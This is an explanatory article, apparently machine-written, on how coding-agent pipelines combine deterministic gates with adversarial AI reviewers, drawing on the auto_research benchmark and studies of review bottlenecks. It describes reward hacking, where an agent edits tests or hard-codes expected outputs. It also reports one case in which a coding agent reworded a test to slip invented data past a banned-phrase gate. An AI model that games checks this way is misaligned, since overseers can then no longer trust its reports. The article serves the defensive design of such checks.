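# Automated quality gates and adversarial AI review in software pipelines run by coding agents

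## How pipelines of coding agents check their work

A coding agent is a large language model that can use tools to read a codebase, edit files, run commands and act on the results. The first frameworks to divide a whole software project among several agents appeared in 2023. In these frameworks, one agent writes down what a feature should do, another designs it, and others write the code and the tests. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of such stages, from request to release.

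Agents make mistakes at every stage, so pipelines put checks between the stages. Some checks are deterministic gates, which apply a fixed rule without any model's judgement and block the next stage on failure. Compilers, test suites, performance benchmarks and linters (programs that flag suspicious patterns in source code) can all serve as gates. Although the rule is fixed, noise in a measurement such as running time can still change the verdict. Other checks are AI reviewers, language models that judge a specification, a design or a code change. Review is called adversarial when the reviewer is instructed to find faults or refute claims, though there is no malicious attacker. Some pipelines add a critic, a second model that challenges the reviewer's findings.

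*Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development. The most common arrangement was a planner, an executor and a reviewer, with the reviewer running the work and feeding the results back. Agents were most mature in stages such as testing, deployment and maintenance, where a computer can run their output and report what happened. The early stages rely more on judgement, because written requirements can't be compiled, and work on these stages consisted almost entirely of academic prototypes. Only 13 of the 92 studies took place in industry.

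### One request and its checks

In an invented example, a town's swimming pool sells lane bookings online. Its manager asks the pipeline to add a feature that lets people cancel a lane up to 24 hours ahead and get their money back.

An agent turns this into a specification, a statement of what the software must do. The gate at this stage can check little more than form. It checks that every requirement has a number and a testable condition, and that no paragraph still reads "to be decided". An AI reviewer then compares the specification with the manager's request and reports two gaps. The specification does not cover customers who paid with a gift voucher. It also doesn't settle whether "24 hours ahead" means "the same time the day before", and the two are an hour apart on the weekend when the clocks change. The agent can settle the clock question by choosing one reading and writing it down.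 Only the manager knows whether vouchers turn into cash, so the pipeline stops and sends that question to a person, which engineers call an escalation.

The design agent proposes a new database table for refunds, a call to the payment company's service and a change to the query behind the booking calendar. A gate compares the new interface with the old one and fails the design if it would break the pool's phone app. The reviewer reads the specification and the design together and finds that if the payment company pays a refund but the pool's database fails to record it, the customer gets the money back and still keeps the lane booking. The design agent receives this finding and changes the order of the steps, and the second version passes.

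Two models can exchange arguments for many rounds, and every round costs money, so pipelines usually cap the attempts, time or spending. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues set such a cap when they screened papers for their review. Two models classified each abstract separately and debated any disagreement for at most three rounds. If they still disagreed, the paper stayed in, because a person can discard an irrelevant paper in a few minutes, while a wrongly excluded one would be missing from the review. The researchers checked the results by hand and found one relevant paper in a sample of 100 that the models had excluded, and 26 irrelevant papers among the 127 that the models had kept. A pipeline that ships payment code needs the opposite default and should block the release if the models still disagree.

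Code goes through the most gates. The compiler, type checker, linter and security scanner run in seconds or minutes and return their error messages directly to the agent, so people don't need to see most of these failures. Once all the checks pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to be reviewed before it is merged into the codebase. An AI reviewer reads the changed lines and, in better setups, also the surrounding code and the specification.

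Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer, which comes from a source called the oracle. The oracle might be a trusted older program. In the pool example it is the specification, under which a customer who cancels 25 hours ahead gets 12 euros back and one who cancels 23 hours ahead is refused. When a test fails, the agent receives the failing case and tries again, perhaps five times, before the pipeline hands the log to a person. An agent that cannot make a test pass may edit the test, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected number. This is called reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without achieving its purpose. Pipelines guard against it by locking the test files or by using held-out tests that the coding agent never sees. Even without any cheating, patches can pass their tests and still fail closer inspection.

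Next, the gate runs a benchmark. It loads the booking calendar a thousand times in the old version and a thousand times in the new one, and blocks the change if the median time rises by more than 5%. The new query looks up refunds separately for every slot, which slows the page from 80 to 110 milliseconds. This is a clear failure, and the agent fixes it by adding a database index. If the slowdown had been 6%, another process on the same machine might have caused it, and it would make sense to measure again before rewriting any code.

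At release, a last gate reads the records of the earlier checks and confirms that each one passed on this exact version. A rule then decides whether a person must review the change. Harjot Gill, who heads CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, described such a rule to Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. He would send changes to payment logic, authorization rules, database schemas or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote the code. The pool's change touches payments and the schema, so it goes to the engineer responsible for payments, who notices a case the specification doesn't cover. If a customer clicks "cancel" twice, two requests can arrive half a second apart and both find the booking still active, so the pool pays the refund twice.

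### Why pipelines combine rules and judgement

Every gate in the story passed the double refund, and would have passed it on every rerun, because no rule covered two clicks. Gates miss faults that their rules don't cover, but they take almost no resources to run and, apart from noise, give the same result for the same input. An agent can therefore check its work against them for hours without supervision.

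An AI reviewer can compare a change with what the manager wanted, which no linter can do. It could have caught the double refund if it had been instructed to look for ways to lose money. But a language model samples its output, so two runs over the same change may produce different findings. Some findings will be wrong, and each wrong one makes the agent retry or takes up a person's time.

Most sensible designs run the quick automated gates first, so that reviewers don't spend effort on code that does not compile. Reviewers then handle the questions that no rule can settle. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, divides the work similarly. Automated tests and manual checks provide evidence that a change works, and review deals with risk, intent and accountability. Some problems found in review can later be caught by a gate. For example, once a reviewer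 notices that a double click can send two cancellations, someone can write a test that sends two at once, and reviewers no longer have to look for that defect.

### Checks in series

When every check must approve before work moves on, the checks stand in series, and two kinds of error matter. A false acceptance is a defective piece of work that a check lets through. A false rejection is a correct piece of work that a check blocks. Write m for the probability that a check misses a defect and f for the probability that it blocks sound work. If the errors of n checks are independent, then

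- the probability that a defect gets past all of them is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ;
- the probability that sound work meets at least one false rejection is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Two checks that each miss 20% of defects would together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If each also blocks 10% of sound work, together they block 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The share of sound work blocked grows quickly with the number of checks. Six checks that each wrongly reject only 5% of sound changes block 26.5% of them at least once.

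Independence is a generous assumption. Let ρ be the correlation between two checks' misses, so that 0 means one check's miss carries no information about the other's, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same defects. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the probability that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With a miss rate m of 20% and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12% of defects. That is three times the 4% expected if the checks were independent. The second check catches 80% of defects on its own but only 40% of those that the first misses. If 300 of 1,000 changes are defective, 36 defective changes pass both checks, compared with 12 under independence. At a correlation of 1, the second check catches no additional defects and only adds false rejections.

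The correlation can also be negative. If two checks each miss 20% of defects but never miss the same one, together they catch every defect, and ρ is −0.25. A type checker and a reviewer that checks whether the code does what was intended might come close to this for some classes of defect, but two reviewers running the same model on the same prompt will not. The arithmetic therefore favors mixing gates with reviewers over adding more of one kind.

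Retrying unchanged work also increases the chance that a defect gets through. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of defects on any one run, its runs vary independently, and an agent may submit the same faulty change up to three times until it gets an approval. The chance that at least one run approves is 1 − 0.8³, about 49%. Rerunning a noisy benchmark until it passes has the same effect. Retries without a real fix therefore need a limit, or a rule that the verdicts of all runs count.

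These rates are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Real rates come from experiments in which someone deliberately plants known defects to see whether a check finds them. One such test of a pipeline used 65 planted defects.

### Why two checks miss the same defects

The most obvious source of correlation is the model, because an agent and a reviewer from the same model family have learned from much the same code, including its flaws. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how defects in training data relate to defects in generated code. In its example, a snippet in the training data uses urllib2, a Python library that no longer exists in Python 3, and a model then uses the library in a program for a different task. The paper covers code generation and does not test reviewers. Still, a model that has learned to treat obsolete code as normal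 seems poorly suited to flag it in a review, and the same concern applies to subtler flaws that no compiler will catch.

Two different models may still share blind spots, especially if they come from the same company. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues built a paper-sifting system that paired different models to reduce shared mistakes. One step paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, both from OpenAI, and the next paired GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from another company. The second pair is more likely to have different blind spots, but the team checked only 50 rejected papers per step, too few to show which pair did better.

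Checks based on the same specification tend to miss the same problems, even when the models running them have nothing in common. In the pool example, the design, code and tests were all based on a specification that didn't mention double clicks. However many reviewers checked the work against that specification, they would all have correctly said it matched.

When the same agent writes the code and its tests, the tests can repeat the agent's misreading of the specification. If it reads "24 hours ahead" as "by midnight the day before", it will write both the code and the tests to match that reading, and the tests will pass. A separate agent that writes tests from the specification, without seeing the code, won't pick up the misreading from the code, but this doesn't help when the specification itself has a gap.

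Some defects are also harder to find than others. Suppose two unrelated reviewers, which share no training data, prompt or document, each miss 2% of the easy defects and 38% of the hard ones, and half the defects are hard. Each reviewer misses 20% overall. Both miss the same (0.02² + 0.38²) ÷ 2, or 7.2%, of defects, nearly double the 4% that independence would give. It is therefore safer to assume some positive correlation between any two checks for the same kind of fault.

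In the extreme case, an agent reviews its own work, and this is common. LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026. Kerner reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, has an obvious interest in the subject. People are still widely involved, as 82% of respondents said developers review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it joins the codebase. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, which an automated gate can do faster.

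### More code than people can review

Organisations accept this because agents produce more code than people can read. Half of LeadDev's respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

Measurements point the same way as those opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August version of the working paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that firms closed in their tracking systems, which the economists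 used to measure finished work, did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out a gain of more than 12%. They attributed the gap to code review, since reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

A revision of 14 November extended the data to August 2026 and made the effects larger. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream about the study, gives the new sample as 720,542 developers at 655 firms. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, lines of code now rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, while the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rises by 56.1%. Closed tasks rise by 13.7%. This result is borderline and just above the upper limit in the August version, so the estimate of how much extra work gets finished is still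 changing. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra defects and sending them back, which fits the numbers, but also points out that bug reports are very different from a count of outages.

The same revision reports that people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. That knowledge takes time to acquire, which helps explain why firms cannot solve the review bottleneck by hiring. In the economists' simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The exact figures in a five-year projection deserve little trust, but the gap between them suggests that faster review could be worth a lot of money, and implies that firms will be strongly tempted to let one model approve what another wrote.

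Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar result using a different method. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, following work through what MIT Sloan summarises as six stages, from writing lines of code through pull requests and merging to release. The gains from AI shrink in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This is fairly close to zero, which would mean that a given amount of AI output requires a fixed number of hours of human work.

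*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized firm that had committed to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review. The share of changes merged and the share later reverted held steady. This is mildly reassuring, though reverts reflect only the defects that somebody noticed.

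Agents don't account for every change in how people review code. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed equally among 228 developers whose repositories had no agent activity, so the cause was broader than the agents' arrival. Reviews in the Jellyfish data were instead slower and more thorough, perhaps because the two samples represent different working cultures.

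Vendors now offer agents that review code. According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, more than one in five reviews on GitHub now involves an agent. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, turned its agent Rovo Dev into a reviewer after its own engineers were waiting an average of 18 hours for a first comment on a pull request. Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents, in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Sonar, the company behind the *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, offers Gitar, which reviews and fixes pull requests until the automatic checks pass. The quality of Gitar's results is therefore limited by the rules in those checks.

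Few buyers can tell how well these checks work. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics at all. A team that doesn't count those defects can't calculate a miss rate or notice that its second reviewer is catching 40% of what it should rather than 80%.

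## A pipeline tested with 65 planted defects

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) reports a test of auto_research, a pipeline of AI agents that analyses X-ray observations and writes its own analysis software. The test used 65 planted defects and 69 changes with no planted defect, so it gives two error rates that most teams lack, one for missed defects and one for false alarms.

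auto_research takes a question from an astronomer, downloads the raw satellite data and returns a report. In one trial it repeated a published measurement of the polarization of X-rays from the black hole system Cygnus X-1, and all 14 quantities agreed with the published values within three standard errors. When the toolkit lacks a tool for the job, the agents write one, and later analyses can use it again. One bad tool can therefore spoil many results. In one benchmark that Zhou cites, an agent wrote 222 tools, and all but seven of them failed on every single input kept back for testing.

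### How a new tool enters the toolkit

An agent called the analyst lead writes a brief for the tool, and a coding agent writes the code and its tests. The submission then goes to a deterministic gate, which applies seven checks:

1. Determinism. A scientific tool must come with a test that runs it twice on real data and compares the outputs. The gate also runs every test twice and requires the same outcome both times.
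2. Tests. The changed test files must pass, with at least one passing test among them.
3. Banned phrases. A scan searches comments, strings and text files for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "dummy data", "for illustration" and "TODO".
4. Fabricated data. The gate rejects placeholder functions and binary data files. Random-number generators and hard-coded arrays have honest uses, so the gate only reports them to the reviewer.
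5. Parsing. The changed Python files must be valid Python.
6. Structure. The tool needs a description that tells other agents how to use it, the change needs a test file, and all files must lie in permitted folders.
7. Provenance. When the tests call the tool, the figures it returns must exist, and the numbers it returns must appear in the output that the pipeline records.

None of this shows that the tool computes the right thing, so an AI reviewer, which Zhou calls the co-lead, judges whether the code follows the brief and whether the tests are adequate. The reviewer receives the brief, the changed code and the gate's report, and it can read the rest of the toolkit.

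The reviewer comes from a different provider than the coding agent. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) had already combined scripted checks with a reviewer from another provider, in a design for supervising AI-run research. One reason for using a different provider is that language models tend to favour their own output, which experiments support. The other is that models trained alike miss the same faults, which Dong and Chen call a conjecture.

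The reviewer also keeps no memory between submissions. Zhou chose this because review agents are more likely to approve vulnerable code when told it was approved before. After a rejection, the coding agent normally revises the tool and submits it again, up to five times in total. If the lead considers a rejection unfounded, it can dispute it, and the reviewer then reviews the same submission again, given its earlier verdict and the lead's reply. Dong and Chen's stricter design bars the agent that produced the work from disputing a finding, in case it persuades the reviewer to drop it. Only a person can supply the grounds for a dispute.

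A tool that passes both checks goes to a working branch of the toolkit. A person decides which tools to promote to the trusted branch, which the agents cannot change. The agents also cannot edit the gate, because a sandbox blocks their access to the code that contains it. If they use all five submissions without passing, the session ends in a declared failure. They are told in their prompts that this carries no penalty, which should make them less likely to fake a success.

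### What stopped each kind of defect

For the benchmark, Zhou inserted each defect into a copy of the toolkit and sent the copy through the gate and then to the reviewer, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Stopped by the gate | Stopped by the reviewer | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, no banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
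| Wrong result, a test exposes it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result, the tests miss it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects built to exploit known gaps in the gate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All planted defects | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Changes with no planted defect | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

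The defects that produce wrong results show how much the gate depends on the tests it runs. Four errors appear twice in the benchmark: a flipped sign in the polarization angle, a confusion of degrees with radians, an inverted calibration date, and bin edges shifted by half a bin. The gate stopped all four when the accompanying test exposed the error and none when it didn't. In normal operation, the coding agent writes the tests.

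The reviewer caught 46 of the 47 defects that got past the gate, or 98%, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 changes with no planted defect, or 58%. Some catches could be luck, since a reviewer that rejected 58% of changes at random would stop about 27 of the 47 defects. To check for this, Zhou had a language model read the reviewer's reasons, and 44 of the 46 rejections named the planted defect. The reasons are better evidence that the reviewer understood the code than the verdicts are.

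Dong and Chen's trial is an extreme example of how little a high catch count can mean. They planted 43 defects in 20 synthetic research records, added 10 clean records, and gave all 30 to a GPT-based reviewer. It found 41 of the defects under the more lenient of two scoring rules, but it blocked all 30 records. They then shuffled which defects belonged to which record 2,000 times, rescoring the same findings each time. On average the reviewer still got credit for 31.8 defects, because it raised so many objections that some matched by chance. A Claude-based reviewer blocked none of the clean records and found 38 defects, compared with 22.4 expected by chance. Each reviewer ran only once, and the answer key was public by mistake, so the results don't establish which is better.

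In other fields, too, reviewers that reject too much catch some defects for the wrong reasons. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to judge hardware designs and checked their explanations. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

Zhou also repeated the benchmark with one check disabled at a time. Without the reviewer, 46 of the 65 defects reached a commit, one fewer than the 47 that passed the gate in the default run. Zhou does not explain the difference. One defect reached a commit in the default run, but none did when the phrase scan or the tool tests were disabled. This was because the reviewer approved the defect in the default run but rejected the identical package in both of these runs.

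### A thousand changes

Half of the changes in the benchmark were defective, which is hopefully worse than most real pipelines. Suppose instead that agents submit 1,000 changes, that 10% of them are defective, and that both checks perform as they did in the benchmark. Counting only the first submission of each change, the expected results are:

| | Gate alone | Gate and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes accepted, of 100 | 72 | 1.5 |
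| Correct changes accepted, of 900 | 900 | 378 |
| Correct changes turned away | 0 | 522 |
| Defective share of accepted changes | 7.4% | 0.4% |

The reviewer makes the accepted code far cleaner, but it rejects more than half of the correct changes. Of the 593 changes it rejects, 522 (88%) are correct, compared with 47% in the benchmark. The reviewer behaves the same way in both cases, but correct changes are more common in the example, so they make up a larger share of the rejections.

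The reviewer stops 71 defects that the gate would accept, but it also rejects 522 correct changes, or about 7.4 for each defect stopped. It is worth using if accepting a defective change does more than 7.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In auto_research, that ratio is probably well above 7.4, because a false rejection uses up one of the five submissions and adds one more review, while a defective tool can feed wrong numbers into every later analysis that uses it.

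One might hope to tell a reviewer these costs and let it find the right balance. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tried this with four AI reviewers and 720 patches, half of which failed their tests. If accepting a bad patch costs C_A and rejecting a good one costs C_R, a reviewer should reject whenever the probability of failure is at least

C_R ÷ (C_A + C_R).

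With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a bad acceptance is ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 9%. The penalties should change only the threshold, since they don't affect whether the patch works. But when the prompt changed the penalties from equal to ten to one, the reviewers' stated probabilities for the same patches changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. For three of the four reviewers, this was clearly more than the variation between identical prompts. Under the ten-to-one prompt, the reviewers' decisions incurred penalties of between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair of patches, whereas rejecting every patch would have incurred 1.

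By the same ten-to-one measure, losses on the 1,000 changes would total 723 units with the gate alone, 537 with both checks, and 900 if the pipeline rejected everything. The reviewer in auto_research would therefore do better than rejecting everything, if its benchmark rates hold. Kudum and colleagues also had ordinary code apply the ten-to-one threshold to the reviewers' probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. All four reviewers' losses fell, but only to between 1.00 and 1.13, because the code accepted almost nothing at that threshold. In a separate design, the reviewer's prompt stated no costs and the reviewer gave only a probability, which code combined with a second model's score before applying the threshold. At ten to one, that design accepted no patches.

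### What five submissions can repair

Each of the 522 correct changes can be submitted four more times, so some may still get through. The number that do depends on whether the reviewer raises its objections every time or only sometimes.

If each review independently has a 58% chance of rejecting a correct change, the chance that a correct change fails five times in a row is 0.58⁵, or about 6.5%. About 59 of the 900 correct changes are then never accepted, and a correct change is submitted 2.2 times on average. If the reviewer instead rejects the same 58% of correct changes every time, all 522 of them fail, and the average rises to 3.3 submissions because each of the 522 uses all five.

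Independent reviews are better for correct changes, but they also help defective ones pass. If the reviewer misses a defect in 1 of 47 reviews and each review is independent, a defective change submitted five times without a fix has a 10% chance of passing. About 7 of the 100 defective changes in the example would then pass, compared with one or two after a single submission.

The evidence is mixed on which assumption is closer to the truth. Mahmud had three models review hardware designs five times each, and 93% to 94% of the designs received the same verdict all five times, which suggests that objections persist. But when Zhou submitted one defect-free package ten times, the GPT reviewers gave differing verdicts.

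In practice the coding agent revises its code to address objections instead of resubmitting it unchanged. Zhou had the pipeline write the same tool 25 times with four different coding models, and 21 of the trials ended in a commit. The reviewer issued 58 rejections, and the gate issued 18, all for banned phrases. The four failed trials all ran out of submissions with an objection from the reviewer still open. Far more trials would have failed if the objections had persisted whatever the agent changed, so revising evidently helps.

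Review does not always help in time. In one attempt to reproduce the Cygnus X-1 results, the reviewer rejected all five submissions of a tool because the code was not robust enough. For example, it reused old output files. The number of objections fell from four in the first round to two in the last, and the coding agent was still making progress when the budget ran out. The pipeline reported that the tool was missing, and it recovered only 8 of the 14 quantities.

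The cost of another attempt also depends heavily on the coding model. The median trial cost $6.50 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $82 with Claude Sonnet 5, where the coding model accounted for 89% of the cost. Wrongly rejecting correct work is therefore much more expensive with some coding models than with others.

### How far to trust the catch rate

Several features of the benchmark may make the reviewer's score of 46 out of 47 overstate its reliability. The simplest is the small sample. With one miss in 47, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from almost zero to about 11%. At 11%, the reviewer in the example would let in eight defective changes.

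Zhou also used this benchmark to choose the reviewer, comparing eight models from five providers. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls (changes without planted defects). The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most controls. Zhou chose gpt-5.6-sol because it caught the most defects. The best of eight scores on a small test is usually partly due to luck, and Zhou did not test the model on new defects to measure how much.

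Eleven of the planted errors came from objections that the reviewer had raised during the pipeline's earlier analyses. Different GPT models filled that role then, so gpt-5.6-sol was not being tested on errors it had found itself, but related models had already shown that a reviewer can find errors of this kind. It caught all eleven, and excluding them leaves a score of 35 out of 36, which is hardly different. The more serious problem is that this way of collecting errors excludes any that no reviewer noticed, and those are the errors it would be most useful to know about.

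Planted defects are often easier to find than natural ones. In Mahmud's test on 42 hardware designs, twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, made by AI code generators, and 9 of 504 artificial ones, each made by changing a single operation in a correct design. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much wider gap among AI code reviewers. Their F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are right, was 0.847 on synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real ones. A gap that large seems unlikely for Zhou's pipeline, because many of its planted defects are subtler than a single changed operation. If its miss rate tripled on natural defects, as in the hardware test, about five of the 100 defective changes would get in.

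During the pipeline's real work, a test with invented data got past both the gate and the reviewer. A tool needed a test with one observation of constant polarization and one of variable polarization, but no such data existed. The lead first told the coding agent that a test never generates data, but later wrote a test itself that fills two files with hand-picked values. The gate rejected the test because it contained the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text but kept the values, and the test then passed the gate. The reviewer approved the tests and cited this one as a strength. Invented inputs with a known answer are normal in software testing, and this test may well be useful, but it broke the pipeline's own rule.

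The false rejection rate has the opposite weakness and is probably too high. Controls are changes without a planted defect, but they can still have other flaws. The three GPT models rejected controls 113 times in total, always judging the tests inadequate and sometimes also objecting to the code. According to Zhou, most of these objections named real weaknesses. Many of the 522 "correct" changes in the example may therefore deserve another round of work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) and Mahmud both report that reviewers also reject correct code, so better controls would probably lower the 58% without bringing it near zero.

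Test adequacy is a matter of degree, and a reviewer can nearly always ask for one more test. Dong and Chen let their reviewer block work only by citing a written rule that a competent reader could apply without further judgement, and they treat its other objections as advice. Even so, their GPT-based reviewer blocked clean records largely because it applied a rule requiring a source for "each numeric entry" to numbers the rule wasn't meant to cover, so they rewrote the rule. A similar limit in auto_research would probably remove many of the false rejections, but a careless version could also let through tests that check nothing, and the gate stopped only two of those nine.

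### What the gate still adds

The reviewer caught every defect that the phrase scan or the tool tests would have stopped, so the gate may add little. Zhou never disabled the whole gate, so the benchmark doesn't measure its effect directly. If the reviewer missed the gate's 18 defects at the same rate as the others, 1 in 47, about 1.4 of the 65 defects would reach a commit without the gate, compared with one in the default run. By this rough estimate, the gate hardly changes the total for this reviewer and these defects.

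The gate matters more with a weaker reviewer. The model that caught only 31 of the 47 defects would miss 16 with the gate in place and, by the same assumption, about 22 without it. The gate also avoids paid reviews of code that fails its own tests, and a coding agent can't change its result by arguing.

The gate often rejects submissions wrongly. It passed all 69 controls, but it rejected 68 of 386 submissions in the 252 coding sessions that Zhou logged. Of these rejections, 52 involved a banned phrase, and the phrase scan produced more false rejections than any other part of the gate. The coding agent can usually fix such a rejection by rewording a comment, but the rejection still uses up a submission.

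Fixed rules have a clearer advantage when a question requires only arithmetic or a lookup. Dong and Chen told an AI reviewer to convert units before claiming that two energies disagreed. On five clean records, it quoted the correct conversion factor but got the multiplication wrong, with errors up to 20 times the difference it was supposed to judge. A four-line script makes the same comparison correctly every time.

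Larger tests had similar results. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, planted 27 defects in medical manuscripts and the code behind them. Their scripts found all 27, while an AI reviewer with one generic prompt found 11. Most of the defects the reviewer missed were in code, bibliographies or style, where the prose gave little sign of them. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a deterministic checker with two AI judges given the same evidence. The checker found all 553 planted faults, while one judge found 61.8% and the other, even with a calculator, found 57.7%. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls.

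The scripts get perfect scores like these on faults that can be written as rules, but auto_research also has many faults that can't. For example, the gate stopped none of the ten hidden limits, because no rule can detect that a plausible constant is the wrong one. Both checks also miss faults in existing code, because they examine only new changes. It was a person who reported that a human-written helper function was dropping the data from one of the satellite's three detectors.

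### Twelve pairs of simulation inputs

In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) tested a reviewer on the faults that their gates could not assess. Their pipeline turns a written request into input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. Deterministic checks test whether the files are formatted correctly, contain physically plausible values and match the request. They also examine the simulation's results.

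During development, the team saw that a valid check can pass work that doesn't match the request. One request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then only monitor the site. The AI-written input files set the rate at 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. The simulation stored everything it injected, so it passed a check that the stored mass equalled the injected mass. The team then added checks that compare the injection rate and schedule with the request.

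They tried an optional AI reviewer, which they call a critic, for contradictions that no rule covered yet. They prepared 12 pairs of inputs not used during development. One input in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted one explicit requirement in the request. All 24 passed the existing deterministic checks, so only the reviewer could tell them apart.

Before the test, Taverniers and colleagues wrote down the criteria the reviewer had to meet to count in the paper's main claims. It had to find at least 10 of the 12 contradictions, approve at least 11 of the 12 valid inputs without edits or human review, and leave everything unrelated to a defect unchanged.

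The reviewer found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 valid inputs and sent the rest to a person. It proposed a correction for each defective input, and seven of these corrections passed the existing checks. One of the seven also changed an unrelated setting, the interval at which the simulation saves statistics. The reviewer failed two of its three conditions, and the team left it out of the main claims.

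Twelve pairs are too few to estimate rates precisely. The 95% interval for the share of valid inputs approved runs from 1.5% to 35.4%, far below the 11 in 12 (92%) that the team required. auto_research's reviewer approved 29 of 69 controls (42%), so it would have failed that requirement too, but Zhou set no such threshold and kept the reviewer.

Both decisions are reasonable because the two pipelines handle rejections differently. In auto_research, most false rejections go back to a coding agent, which can try again for a few dollars, or a few tens of dollars with an expensive model. In the simulation pipeline, inputs the reviewer flagged went to an expert. If 900 of 1,000 inputs were valid and the reviewer behaved as it did in the test, the expert would have to read 825 of them.

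## A specification enforced by 28 automatic gates

The AI reviewers in auto_research and the simulation pipeline rejected a great deal of sound work. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by not letting language models block work. An agent generates code from a structured specification, and 28 deterministic gates control whether the work can proceed.

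The theory behind it comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who argued in 1964 that people can't directly perceive that a building fits its surroundings. They only notice misfits, such as a leaking roof. Chen and Cheng define fit for software in the same negative way. If M is the list of misfits that the gates can detect, a piece of software a fits when

m(a) = 0 for every m in M,

where m(a) is 1 if the software has misfit m and 0 if it doesn't. A pass therefore covers only the misfits on the list, and only if every check actually ran.

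The traditional builders Alexander described had grown up with their village's way of building, whereas a language model has learned from many codebases but not from the team's own. Chen and Cheng therefore expect it to drift back to common coding habits regardless of the prompt, and use gates to enforce the team's conventions.

They tested the idea on the server side of a system for managing Scrum, a way of organising a software team's work. Claude models generated the code from 64 specifications. Whenever the gates or design patterns changed, the team deleted the code and had the models regenerate it. The specifications run to about 40,000 lines, compared with 24,000 lines of production code, though about half of the specification lines are formatting and recurring structure.

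### The five kinds of gate

Each specification covers one use case, such as cancelling a lane booking at the swimming pool. That specification would list the inputs (a booking number and a reason), the rules, and scenarios such as the 12-euro refund for cancelling 25 hours ahead.

One gate is a linter for the specification. Its 39 rules check the format of the files and whether they agree with each other. The specification would fail if a scenario cited a missing requirement.

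Another gate runs the generated tests twice, once with the data held in memory and once with a real PostgreSQL database and message delivery. The code must pass both times, so a refund that works in memory but never reaches the database would fail. The gate also runs permanent tests of the architecture, which check, for example, that business rules don't depend on database code.

Eighteen structural gates compare the code and tests for each use case with its specification. Some check that every scenario has a test, and others check how the web interface handles errors. Several trace each declared field through the program. If the pool's app sends a reason for cancelling and the service never reads it, the gate detects the unread field, even though every file can look correct on its own.

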